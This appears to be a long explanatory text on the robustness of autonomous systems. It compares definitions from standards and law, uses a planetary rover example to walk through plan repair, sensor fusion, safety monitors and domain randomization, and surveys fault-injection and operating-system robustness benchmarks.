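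The categories also overlap. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, simulated attacks on an engine's cooling system. In one, the attacker subtracted a fixed amount from the temperature readings so that the cooling would not always start when it should. Castiglioni and colleagues put their work in the fourth category and treat the attacker as part of the unpredictable environment. An engineer could equally put the false readings under input/output robustness, or follow Avižienis and colleagues and call the attack a malicious fault.

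### Standards and law for artificial intelligence

The international vocabulary for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system meets this definition literally, because "any circumstances" includes someone deliberately destroying its sensors. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to specify which circumstances it covers.

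It also compares a system's performance with its own performance in other conditions, rather than with what its users need. Suppose one rock detector finds 60% of the rocks in both good light and glare, while another finds 98% in good light and 90% in glare. Only the first has maintained its level of performance, but a geologist would choose the second. Castiglioni and colleagues describe robustness as tolerating changes in the environment while preserving the original behaviour. This definition has a similar problem, because the original behaviour may have been poor.

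Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define robustness, but Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system and its environment. It adds that redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, may provide robustness. The Act therefore treats resilience to a system's own faults as part of robustness, whereas the LAAS group classes it separately as fault tolerance.

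Article 15 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity rather than robustness. These attacks include inputs designed to make a model err, but machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to such inputs adversarial robustness. A company could therefore have one team working on "robustness" in the researchers' sense and another in the Act's sense, and the two might share no tests.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

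### Malfunction and insufficiency in cars

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law in the EU. Car makers use two international safety standards that divide the subject much as the LAAS group did. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for example when a camera fails or a program contains a bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the intended design was not good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

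The CMU slides describe an aircraft accident that shows why a standard for malfunctions is not enough. A Lufthansa aircraft's designers had assumed that its wheels turn whenever it is on the ground, so the software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning. When the aircraft landed on a wet runway in 1993, the wheels did not turn. The software worked as specified and overrode the pilot's attempt to use reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

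An investigator using the car makers' categories would call this an insufficiency. Under the LAAS definitions the answer is less clear. The wet runway belonged to the environment, but the false assumption was a deficiency in the system's knowledge, which Lussier and colleagues assigned to fault tolerance. The two sets of categories also differ on the loose sand, which was a design fault under the LAAS definitions. ISO 21448 counts gaps in the specification as insufficiencies, so it would group the sand with the unmapped ridge.

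The two standards also concern safety alone, so a car that stopped at every puddle might satisfy both of them.

### Four events under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four events on the rover: a low sun blinds its camera, the camera fails, a message from Earth has text where a number belongs, and an intruder sends the rover false coordinates in the correct format. Some entries are interpretations, because few of the definitions come with examples this specific.

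| | Sun glare | Camera failure | Malformed message | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lussier and colleagues | Robustness | Fault tolerance | Fault tolerance, as an interaction fault | Unclear |
| Avižienis and colleagues | Robustness, if glare is an external fault | Fault tolerance for the rover, robustness for its planner | Robustness | Robustness |
| IEEE | Robustness | Robustness only for a component that receives invalid data as a result | Robustness | Not covered, because the input is valid |
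| Kazman and colleagues, traditional reading | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness, if false coordinates are a faulty input |
| Schloss Dagstuhl | Robustness to unpredictable environments | Robustness to faults | Input/output robustness | No category of its own |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
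| Car safety standards | ISO 21448 | ISO 26262 | ISO 26262, if a malfunction caused it | Neither; a separate standard covers security |

The definitions of robustness in the table disagree least about glare, which all of them can include. They disagree about the camera failure because some consider where the problem started, while others consider only whether the system handled it.

The malformed message fits awkwardly into input/output robustness. A distance reading can be wrong by a centimetre or a metre, so one can check whether a small error had a small effect. When a field that should hold a number contains the word "north", the size of the error is much less obvious. The Dagstuhl participants identified sizing such errors as a major challenge for systems that work in discrete steps, where engineers first have to define a suitable measure of distance.

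The definitions differ most on attacks. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attacker as another source of external faults, whatever the attacker intends. The AI Act separates attacks from other problems, with good reason, because an attacker, unlike a physical obstacle, looks for whatever the designers overlooked and tries again after failing. The IEEE definition covers attackers who send malformed inputs but not those who send well-formed, false ones, although the second kind is probably more dangerous.

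### Robustness and resilience

Article 15 uses "resilient" to explain what robustness requires, and many engineers use the two words interchangeably. Laprie (2008) tried to separate them in *From Dependability to Resilience*, defining resilience as the persistence of service that people can justifiably trust "when facing changes". The security researcher Dacier later adopted this definition. In this distinction, robustness concerns external faults, while resilience concerns changes in what a system has to do, in its surroundings or in its technology. In the slides, Laprie calls this "change tolerance" and divides the changes into foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseen.

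If controllers on Earth replace the rover's planning software halfway through a mission and the rover keeps working, that is resilience by Laprie's definition. It has little to do with robustness, because a planned upgrade is not a fault. The distinction is weaker when the change is sudden and unforeseen, because Laprie counts new types of threat as changes, and a new type of attack is also an external fault.

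Other engineers use "resilience" to mean recovery. Strigini (2012) explains in *Fault tolerance and resilience* that the word comes from the Latin for jumping back. The CMU slides define it as the ability to recover from an unexpected failure. By that definition, the rover's smooth upgrade shows no resilience, because there was no failure to recover from.

Strigini compares two computers in a place with strong electromagnetic noise. Heavy shielding protects the first, so the noise hardly affects it. The second lacks this shielding and suffers frequent brief failures, but it always recovers in time to maintain correct service. The computers are equally dependable there, though many people would call only the second resilient.

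The second computer's ability to recover may also help against trouble that shielding can't stop. But if further tests showed that it sometimes failed to recover, the shielded computer would be the better choice for that place, whether or not it counts as resilient. Strigini concludes that evidence of recovery is useful mainly for estimating how dependable a system will be across a range of situations, and that the estimate also requires knowing how likely each situation is.

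Castiglioni and colleagues include both computers' strategies under robustness. They call a drone adaptable if it returns to its course within a given time after a gust blows it off, and reliable if the gust barely moves it. Their "reliable" is close to what many engineers call robust, but differs from reliability as Avižienis and colleagues define it.

### The same word for different tests

Confusion over the word has had serious consequences in court. Ladkin describes two English cases about Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office used in its branches. In 2010 prosecutors accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch, of causing shortfalls in its accounts. They conceded that Horizon was not perfect but called it robust, and argued that Misra would have noticed any real computer problem. The court convicted Misra, who went to prison. (The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.)

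In a civil case in 2019, the Post Office's lawyer used "robust" in another sense, to mean that Horizon had measures to prevent bugs and to limit the damage when bugs occurred. In dependable computing, these are called fault avoidance and fault tolerance. Neither this meaning nor the earlier one was the IEEE definition, and invalid input was not among the issues in the case. The judge found that Horizon had produced transactions that no user had entered, which could have happened even if it had handled every invalid input correctly.

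Engineers can misunderstand each other in the same way even when no one intends to mislead. Suppose two teams test the rover. The first bombards its interface with valid and exceptional inputs. *Robustness testing*, a page from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME), describes this approach. Such tests usually have a simple criterion: "if it does not crash or hang, then it is robust". The team sends the rover 10,000 malformed messages, and the software never crashes. The second team sends the rover across a yard with unmapped ridges and a low sun, and counts how often it meets the orbiter.

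Both teams can cite the IEEE definition, since one tested invalid inputs and the other stressful conditions. But a rover that ignored every message and never moved would pass the invalid-input test and fail the stress test. A rover that crossed every ridge would pass the stress test even if it crashed at the first malformed message.

Two teams that both test in difficult surroundings can still disagree without either making a mistake. Strigini points out that if a system copes better with one type of disturbance than another, its score depends on the mix. For example, rover X might complete 95% of its runs in glare and 60% of its runs with ridges, while rover Y completes 80% of each. In a test with four glare runs for every ridge run, X scores 88% and Y scores 80%. If the proportions are reversed, X scores 67% and Y still scores 80%. A team using the first mix would recommend X, and a team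 using the second would recommend Y.

Ladkin advises courts to ask for details of a system's design and its observed failure rates before accepting that it is robust. Buyers of a rover could ask for similar details. A buyer can check the claim that "the message software did not crash on any of 10,000 malformed messages", even though it is less impressive than "the rover is robust".

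## How does an autonomous system keep working in an adverse environment?

A rover that meets an unfamiliar ridge needs to do more than stop. *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* divides the mechanisms that let a robot keep working into two families. In one, the robot uses the same process in every situation. It observes its surroundings and chooses among many possible actions, so an obstacle only changes which action looks best. In the other, the robot follows a normal procedure until it detects an adverse situation, and then starts a contingency procedure.

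Both families have a counterpart in fault tolerance. Constant observing and choosing resembles fault masking, because three voting units also work the same way whether or not one is wrong. Contingency procedures resemble error detection and recovery, and likewise are useless if nothing triggers them. Constant choice needs no trigger, but it takes computing time even on easy ground and, like voting, can hide trouble. For example, if a rover repeatedly steers around soft sand without reporting it, its operators may not notice that it is entering a dune field.

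### One blocked route

Suppose the rover has just photographed rock A. It still has to photograph rock B, then rock C, and transmit the pictures when the orbiter rises at minute 90. Each drive takes 20 minutes and each photograph takes 5. Rock B will be in shadow from minute 60. An unmapped ridge lies across the direct route to B.

A planner can prepare for unforeseen problems by deciding as little as possible in advance. In least-commitment planning, as Lussier and colleagues describe it, the plan leaves some freedom in the order of actions, their timing and their use of resources. The rover's drive and photograph take 25 minutes and the shadow arrives at minute 60, so the plan can have the rover leave by minute 35 rather than at minute 0. A delay of up to 35 minutes then requires no change to the plan. A plan that fixed every start to the minute would fail at the first delay, even with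 time to spare.

One planner of this kind, built at LAAS, can also execute and repair its plans. According to Lemai and Ingrand's *Interleaving Temporal Planning and Execution*, when a task fails, the planner first tries another way of doing it if the plan allows one, then repairs the plan, then replans from scratch.

At minute 10 the rover reaches the ridge and its drive task fails. The least demanding response is task retry, in which the executive layer repeats the task or picks an alternative. The rover backs up and approaches again a few metres to the left, which takes five minutes. A retry works if the problem was brief, such as a shadow mistaken for a rock, but the ridge is still there. In loose sand, a retry can make things worse because the wheels dig deeper each time.

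The next response is modality switching, which keeps the task but changes how the rover does it. The rover stops following the path it planned from its map and drives slowly towards B without one, steering away from whatever its laser detects. It follows the foot of the ridge for ten minutes and finds no gap.

At minute 25 the executive layer has no alternatives left, so the planner tries plan repair. Lemai and Ingrand's system first removes the failed task's expected effects from the plan but keeps the later tasks. Photographing B requires the rover to be at B, and the failed drive was supposed to take it there, so that requirement is now unmet. The planner then searches for tasks to add that would meet it, and finds a 25-minute detour around the southern end of the ridge. The rover would reach B at minute 50, finish the photograph at 55, and finish at C by minute 80, ten minutes before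 the orbiter rises.

The rover can keep compressing its pictures of rock A while the planner searches for a repair, because the system runs in short cycles. In each cycle, it reads the latest reports, spends a limited share of the time on repair, and starts any task that is due. Before starting a task, the system checks that the plan still supports it, and postpones the task if not.

Repaired plans can include unnecessary steps. In Lemai and Ingrand's example, a two-armed robot has to bring two objects to the same place, and it drops one on its way to collect the other. The repaired plan sends it to collect the second object and then to pick up the dropped one. The robot then returns needlessly to where it collected the second object, because the old plan's last drive started there and the repair adds tasks without removing old ones. Repair can also fail if the deadlines leave no room for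 new tasks. It works best when the plan has slack and contains tasks that do not depend on each other.

Suppose the ridge also blocks the southern detour, and the rover discovers this at minute 40. Its last resort is to replan. It stops somewhere safe, abandons the old plan and makes a new one from its current position and remaining goals. If this takes five minutes, the rover can no longer reach B before the shadow does, so the new plan drops B. The rover drives 30 minutes to C, finishes the photograph at minute 80 and still meets the orbiter. This is acceptable service at best, and it requires a planner that can give up a goal. Lemai and Ingrand listed this ability as an open problem, and had not yet finished the replanning part of their system.

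Trying the responses that use the fewest resources first is a reasonable default, but it isn't always best. The retry and the slow drive along the ridge took 15 minutes. If the camera had shown at the start that the ridge was 200 metres long, the rover could have gone straight to plan repair and used those minutes to look for another way to B.

### Learning when to switch

*Robel* (Morisset, Infantes and colleagues, 2004) studied switching between navigation methods, or modalities, on a real robot. Every navigation method has weaknesses. A robot that counts wheel turns loses track of its position as the wheels slip. A laser is usually reliable indoors, but in a long corridor it has little to measure in the direction of travel. The "elastic band" steering method bends a planned path around obstacles and works well over long distances, but a moving obstacle can trap the band against a fixed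 one. Over several kilometres of driving with five modalities, none succeeded in every kind of situation the robot met, but at least one succeeded in each.

The robot therefore needed a rule for choosing. Morisset and colleagues described its situation by a state *s*, which recorded how cluttered the surroundings were, how well the robot knew its position, what sort of area it was in and which modality it was using. From experience, the robot estimated the probability *P*ₐ(*s*′|*s*) that modality *a* would take it from state *s* to state *s*′, and the average cost *C*(*a*, *s*, *s*′) of that step, based on travel time. A standard algorithm then finds the modality with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. If *V*(*s*) is that lowest cost, and *V* is zero at the goal, then

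*V*(*s*) = minₐ Σ *P*ₐ(*s*′|*s*) [*C*(*a*, *s*, *s*′) + *V*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over all the states *s*′ that might come next.

For example, suppose a fast modality crosses a room in 30 seconds, but getting stuck adds 90 seconds. In a cluttered room it gets stuck half the time, so its expected time is 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 seconds, and a slow modality that always takes 50 seconds is better. In an open room the fast modality gets stuck one time in ten, so its expected time is 39 seconds and the robot should use it.

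Morisset and colleagues tested this choice with two modalities, one that planned a path and used the elastic band, and one that only reacted to nearby obstacles. During 83 runs in a large open space, the robot learned to prefer planned paths. The researchers then added narrow obstacles, and the path-planning modality failed six times in the next nine runs, always in heavy clutter. From the 101st run, the robot switched to the reactive modality whenever the clutter increased and switched back when it decreased, and the path-planning modality did not fail again. After the researchers removed the obstacles, the robot used planned paths throughout its last 21 runs.

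The experiment shows that a robot can learn when to switch, but not that learning is necessary. Morisset and colleagues did not compare their controller with a simple hand-written rule, such as "use the reactive modality when clutter exceeds a certain level", which might have done as well without the six failures.

### Combining sensors

A rover can choose a good route only if it knows roughly where the ridge is. Lussier and colleagues name two ways to improve that knowledge. One is functional redundancy, such as having several sensors that can all detect obstacles. The other is to manage uncertainty explicitly, for example with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with new measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

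Suppose the rover believed that the ridge was 10 metres away and has since driven 1 metre towards it. It predicts a distance of 9.0 metres. Because the wheels may have slipped, the standard deviation of this prediction is 0.4 metres, which gives a variance of 0.16. The laser now measures 9.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, a variance of 0.04. The filter calculates a weight, called the gain:

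*K* = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

The new estimate is 80% of the way from the prediction to the measurement, at 9.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 9.4 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 0.16 = 0.032, so its standard deviation is about 0.18 metres, slightly smaller than the laser's.

The camera, which is less precise, measures 9.1 metres with a variance of 0.16. The gain is only 0.032 / 0.192, or one sixth, so the estimate moves to 9.35 metres and its standard deviation falls to about 0.16 metres. The camera adds little while the laser is working, but if the laser failed, the camera could still correct the prediction.

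A simple filter uses the variances its designers give it, even when conditions make a sensor less accurate. If glare makes the camera report 4.0 metres but the filter still uses a variance of 0.16, the estimate drops from 9.4 to 8.5 metres. Designers can prevent this by adding a check that compares each reading with the current estimate. For the camera, the difference should have a standard deviation of about 0.44 metres. A difference of 5.4 metres is twelve times that, so the rover should ignore the reading. The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A dust storm that affects both the laser and the camera breaks this assumption, much as a shared design fault defeats a majority vote.

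Noise that remains in the sensor data can cause unnecessary replanning. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues added random errors to the depth camera of a simulated drone. The errors made obstacles look larger, so the drone kept changing routes that were clear. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres, the drone's average flight time rose from 124 to 262 seconds and its success rate fell from 100% to 82%. Replanning kept most of the flights going, but they used about twice the energy.

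### One mechanism for two kinds of trouble

Rejecting the camera's reading of 4.0 metres is the right response whether the cause is glare or a broken camera. Modality switching also has the advantage of working when the cause is unknown. If a way of driving that depends on the camera stops working, the rover can switch to one that uses the laser. Alexis (2020) makes the same argument for diverse sensors in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*.

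Some parts of a robot have more redundancy than others. Wan and colleagues also flipped single bits in the simulated drone's calculations and found that errors in perception did less harm than errors in planning or control. If one point in the drone's three-dimensional map is wrong, neighbouring points may still show where the obstacle is, but a steering command has no similar backup. *Fault tolerant planning* deliberately added the missing redundancy by giving the robot several different planning models.

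When the same switching mechanism handles both glare and a broken camera, the rover doesn't need to identify the cause immediately, but the cause still matters later. The rover can use its camera again once glare passes, whereas a broken camera permanently removes one of its alternatives, and its operators should know this before they send it somewhere that needs two. The mechanism should therefore report each switch, and the rover should retest the suspect sensor when conditions improve.

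### Why robustness does not ensure safety

All the mechanisms used on the blocked route search for a way to finish the mission, but they don't check whether that way is dangerous unless the designers built such a check into every option. For example, a rover that is good at finding alternatives may well try to climb the ridge if it finds a place where the slope is only 28 degrees.

More alternatives can also create more opportunities for mistakes. Morisset and colleagues used a planner to generate 42 modalities for an outdoor robot from 16 basic functions. Each was valid according to the planner's model, and the robot would then learn by trial where each one worked. Gaining robustness this way takes little effort, but engineers can hardly test every modality in every situation beforehand.

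A safety bag checks commands rather than the software that produces them. It intercepts each action that a user or component requests and rejects any that would break one of a fixed set of safety rules. In the LAAS robots, the safety bag is a component between the decisional and functional layers. Its rules might forbid climbing slopes of more than 25 degrees or driving while the arm is extended. When the safety bag rejects an action, the executive layer can treat this as another failed task and try something else.

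The safety bag depends on sound rules and accurate information. If a faulty sensor reports a dangerously steep slope as 10 degrees, the safety bag lets the rover climb it. If the rules are too strict, the rover stays safe but cannot move. Refusing a command is also not enough when a system is already moving, such as a car on a motorway, because doing nothing can be the most dangerous option.

### Training across varied conditions

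Since 2005 many engineers have moved from written procedures to learned policies, which here means neural networks that take in sensor readings and put out actions. Nobody lists a policy's alternatives, so its designers have to provide robustness in other ways, mainly through training.

The usual method is domain randomization. Engineers train the policy in a simulator that randomly varies lighting, textures, friction, weights or delays, in the hope that the policy will handle the real world as one more variation. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the visual version to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method does not make up for every flaw in a simulator. In 2018 another group found that varying the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot and had to improve their model of its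 motors first.

*VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid that uses a camera to walk, changing the light and the camera position between trials. The policy succeeded in 90% of trials if its training had varied both, and in 41% if its training had varied neither. Varying only the light gave 87%, and varying only the camera position gave 48%, so nearly all the benefit came from varying the light.

Training a system under varied conditions can make it perform worse when conditions stay the same. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a simulated robot learned to grasp a screw. When the background changed during the test, the policy trained with varied backgrounds succeeded 77.5% of the time, while the policy trained without them never succeeded. When the background stayed the same, the policy trained without varied backgrounds succeeded more often, 87.5% of the time against 72.5%. A factory that controls its lighting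 and backgrounds might therefore reasonably choose the less robust policy.

There is less evidence from real robots. *AffordSim* (2026) tested policies on a real robot that had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The best policy succeeded in one of ten trials when trained with the objects in fixed positions, and in three of ten when trained with the same number of demonstrations but with positions varied within 10 centimetres. It succeeded five times with a 20-centimetre range and four times with a 30-centimetre range. These wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, up to 2,700 instead of 300, so the range alone may not explain the gain. The drop from five successes to four is a difference of only one trial.

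*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) shows why simulated results need careful interpretation. A policy trained without random variations stayed upright about as often as the normal policy when tested in a simulator that also lacked them. Policies trained this way failed on the real bicycle, which vibrated strongly and immediately fell over.

In each of these cases, engineers decided what to vary. Domain randomization therefore prepares a policy mainly for the kinds of difficulty they anticipated, even if they didn't choose the particular lighting or friction it will meet. If training never included anything like a ridge, the policy may behave unpredictably when it reaches one.

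### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot can try to detect when it has left familiar conditions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe FIPER, a monitor that combines two signals and needs no examples of failure.

One signal measures how unfamiliar the observations are. Engineers take a neural network *g* with fixed random weights and train another network *f* to match its outputs, using only observations from successful runs. The score for a new observation *O* is the distance between the two outputs, ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖. It is small when *O* resembles the observations used to train *f*, and tends to be larger otherwise.

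An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, because a policy may work well even with a new tablecloth. FIPER therefore also checks whether the policy is uncertain about what to do. It samples many possible action sequences from the policy and measures their entropy, which is low when they cluster around a few options and high when they scatter in every direction, a stronger warning of failure. Variance would be misleading because it is also high when half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though the policy then has two clear options.

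FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from a few successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the probability of a false alarm in runs of the same kind. Römer and colleagues tested it in five simulated and real environments and found that it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods.

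Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but the monitor can then miss failures that trigger only one. If the rover sees an unfamiliar kind of sand that looks like firm ground, the policy may choose to drive straight on with high confidence, and the monitor won't raise an alarm. The statistical guarantee doesn't help because it limits only false alarms, not missed failures.

The thresholds can also rest on very little data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a different monitor, whose alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs. Each simulated task had 50 such runs, but the real-robot task had only 10. With 10 runs, the 95th percentile is close to the highest score, so one unusual run can shift the threshold a lot.

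### Falling back to a minimal-risk state

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safer to do. For a car, the last step is usually to reach a minimal-risk state, such as being stopped at the side of the road. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a series of fallbacks that gradually bring the car to such a state.

In one design, a program ranks the manoeuvres available to a car, and a separate verifier checks the best one before the car carries it out. Each manoeuvre comes with a planned path and a fail-safe path. The verifier works out everywhere other vehicles could be under worst-case assumptions, and rejects the manoeuvre if the fail-safe path crosses any of those places. The program then offers the next-best manoeuvre. If no normal manoeuvre passes, the car can continue its last one, then follow a fail-safe path, and finally make an emergency stop.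 The verifier doesn't check the emergency stop, because nothing is left to try after it, so the stop has to be very simple and reliable.

Spieker and colleagues tested the design in a simulated lane change. They deliberately made the rule for changing lanes too optimistic, and another car approached fast from behind in the target lane. Without the verifier, the car chose to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, it stayed in its lane and slowed down until the other car had passed. This single scenario shows that the verifier can prevent a crash, but not how often it would do so on real roads. It also tested fault tolerance more than robustness, because the problem started with a bad rule in the car's own software.

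The verifier resembles a safety bag, but it can suggest alternatives as well as refuse commands. Both depend on the information they receive, so the verifier cannot account for a vehicle that the sensors have missed. An emergency stop also carries risks, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. A planetary rover can usually stop safely, unless it stops in a shadow where its solar panels cannot charge the batteries.

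### The 2005 advice on learning

*Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* advised designers to keep learning out of critical systems. Lussier and colleagues had given grounds for this advice the year before, when they noted that some planning methods had been shown to be sound (their conclusions are true if the system's assumptions are) but neural networks had not. The objection also applies to today's learned policies. FIPER and the car's verifier are useful largely because nobody can show beforehand that the software they monitor will act correctly.

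A system that learns while it works may also behave differently from the one that engineers tested, and it may have to fail in order to learn. The robot in *Robel* had to fail six times to learn that planned paths worked badly in clutter. That is acceptable in a laboratory but not on another planet, where one failure may end the mission. These are strong objections to learning during a mission, but they apply much less to the policies in *VLK* and *ARSTAG*, which engineers train in advance and can test before use. Such policies can make most of their mistakes in a simulator, although the bicycle shows that the simulator won't reveal all of them.

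Engineers no longer treat the advice as a general ban. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, on routes planned by a learned model, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set the waypoints that human planners normally choose. A bad route could have damaged or stranded the rover, which nobody can repair.

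The engineers let the learned model make a critical decision, but checked its commands before sending them to Mars. The model did its planning on Earth, where they ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. A robot that has to react within a second can't wait for a check like that, so it needs a faster one on board.

The published evidence for policies that control a robot directly would not yet satisfy a cautious engineer. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on transferring learned skills, for example from simulators to real robots. In 145 of the papers, the experiment isolated the effect of what the robot reused. Only 15 of the papers also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

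## How is robustness to invalid and badly timed inputs measured?

Input robustness is a component's ability to behave correctly when it receives invalid or badly timed inputs, which is one half of the IEEE definition of robustness. Engineers can test software against bad inputs far more thoroughly than they can test a robot against bad terrain, because a computer can generate thousands of bad inputs overnight and a crash in simulation damages no hardware.

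An input can have an invalid value, such as a command to turn a camera by 4,000 degrees. It can also have a valid value but arrive at the wrong time, such as a command to extend a rover's arm while the rover is driving fast. Most early tests dealt only with values. Timing matters more for a robot than for most software because a robot does several things at once, and some of them are dangerous together.

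### Faults, activity, readouts and measures

Tests of this kind are usually fault injection experiments, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults or errors and watch how the system reacts. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such an experiment by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

- Faults: what the testers inject, for example 200 corrupted commands.
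- Activity: what the system is doing at the time, for example the five-rock mission.
- Readouts: what the testers record, such as replies, error messages and crashes.
- Measures: the figures they calculate from the rest, such as the share of corrupted commands that the rover rejected.

Other engineers call the faults a faultload and the activity a workload. Testers have to report both, because an injected fault can stay dormant. Suppose they inject 100 faults, 30 stay dormant, and the rover handles 63 of the other 70. They could correctly report that it handled 90% of the active faults, or that 93% of the injected faults did no harm. Only the first figure measures how well the rover's protection works.

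The choice of readouts can also change the verdict. In *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, Arlat and Moraes consider a run in which the software returns an error code and then delivers a wrong result. Testers who go by the first event will record a detected error, while those who give priority to failures will record a failure. Arlat and Moraes therefore want experimenters to publish detailed records so that others can reclassify the runs to suit their own needs.

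### Coverage

The usual measure in these experiments is coverage, a conditional probability:

*C* = P(correct handling | a fault has occurred)

If testers inject *n* faults and the system handles *N* of them correctly, they estimate coverage, *C*, as *N*/*n*. They also have to decide how long to wait for the system to handle each fault. Arlat and colleagues treat coverage as a function of time, *C*(*t*), the probability that the system has handled the fault within time *t*. Stopping early can only lower the estimate of eventual coverage. If the rover handles 940 of 1,000 faults within ten seconds and would handle 20 more within a minute, testers who stop watching after ten seconds will estimate 94% instead of 96%.

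How often a system fails depends on both its coverage and how often faults occur. On average, a rover with 99% coverage and 100 faults a year mishandles one fault a year, while a rover with 90% coverage and two faults a year mishandles one every five years.

The mix of faults matters as well. Arlat and Moraes give an example with three software modules and 150 injected faults in each. The system detected 100 faults in the first module, 110 in the second and 140 in the third, so overall coverage was 350/450, or 78%. But the first module was also the least reliable, and 80% of real faults would occur there, against 15% in the second module and 5% in the third. Weighted accordingly, coverage is

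0.80 × 67% + 0.15 × 73% + 0.05 × 93% ≈ 69%

The system did not change between the two figures. To avoid this kind of bias, Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both faults and activities from those that engineers expect in operation. This is hard for a new robot because nobody has a record of its faults yet. Winter, Sârbu and colleagues note in *The Impact of Fault Models on Software Robustness Evaluations* that the choice of faults considerably influences the results.

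### From random data to operating-system benchmarks

Many of the methods came from tests of operating systems. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin fed random data to Unix programs around 1990 and watched for crashes and hangs, a method engineers now call fuzzing. The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University chose its inputs more deliberately. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) tested 233 functions that programs use to request operating system services, such as reading a file.

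The Ballista team wrote a short list of awkward and ordinary values for each data type. The list for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer can store. The list for files included one open for reading, one open for writing and one that the test had already deleted. The tests depended on the type of each input and not on what the function did, so 190 values across 20 data types were enough for all 233 functions. A function with three inputs and ten values for each would get 1,000 tests without anyone writing a test for it.

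The tests include ordinary values because one bad value can mask the effect of another. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever else was wrong with it. An invalid memory address crashed the program only when the length was sensible, so a test that used only bad values would have missed the problem.

Any such test needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the behaviour was correct. Ballista's was simply "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". The team graded failures on a scale that Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had defined, and whose initials spell CRASH:

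- Catastrophic: the whole system crashes or hangs.
- Restart: the program that made the call hangs.
- Abort: that program terminates abnormally.
- Silent: the function reports no error when it should have.
- Hindering: the function reports the wrong error.

Ballista could not detect the last two, because that would have required a description of what each function was supposed to do. For a rover, they might be the worst of the five except for a crash of the whole system. An abort is easy to notice, but a program that wrongly records a photograph as saved may delete the original.

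Kropp and colleagues tested ten mature commercial operating systems. In each system, between 42% and 63% of the functions had at least one robustness problem, and the normalised failure rate was between 10% and 23% of tests. By the end of the project, the team had tested 30 systems and found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system with a single bad call.

Ballista called one function at a time, whereas the DBench benchmark ran a realistic workload. Powell, Arlat and colleagues describe in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems* how Kanoun and co-authors used DBench in 2005 to compare six versions of Windows with four of Linux. A program imitated a busy email server, and the benchmark intercepted its requests to the operating system, corrupted some and passed them on. The testers recorded whether the operating system returned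 an error code, raised an exception, panicked, hung or gave no signal, and compared how often each happened.

Researchers were late to apply this kind of testing to autonomous systems. Laranjeiro's *A Perspective on Three Decades of Software Robustness Assessment* (2022) reviews 145 works from 1990 to 2020, and most of those on autonomous and adaptive systems date from the last decade. The review excludes research closely tied to machine learning. The difficulties Laranjeiro identifies in the operating-system tests include finding a workload that exercises enough of the software and an oracle that can recognise less obvious failures.

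### Badly timed requests on the Dala rover

Powell and colleagues worked on both difficulties with Dala, an experimental robot at LAAS that they configured as a planetary rover. They tested its functional layer, the bottom of the three layers. The executive layer above can send it a request at any time, without waiting for earlier activities to finish. This keeps the upper layers simple, but it means that the functional layer sometimes receives a request that would be dangerous in its current state. It then has to protect itself by rejecting the request or by interrupting whatever is already running. (It could also put the request in a queue, but the delay might upset its real-time control.)

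The researchers wrote down 21 safety properties that the functional layer had to enforce, in four families:

- Initialisation: a module must have initialised successfully before it executes anything else.
- Interruption: an activity must stop when a request arrives that has priority over it.
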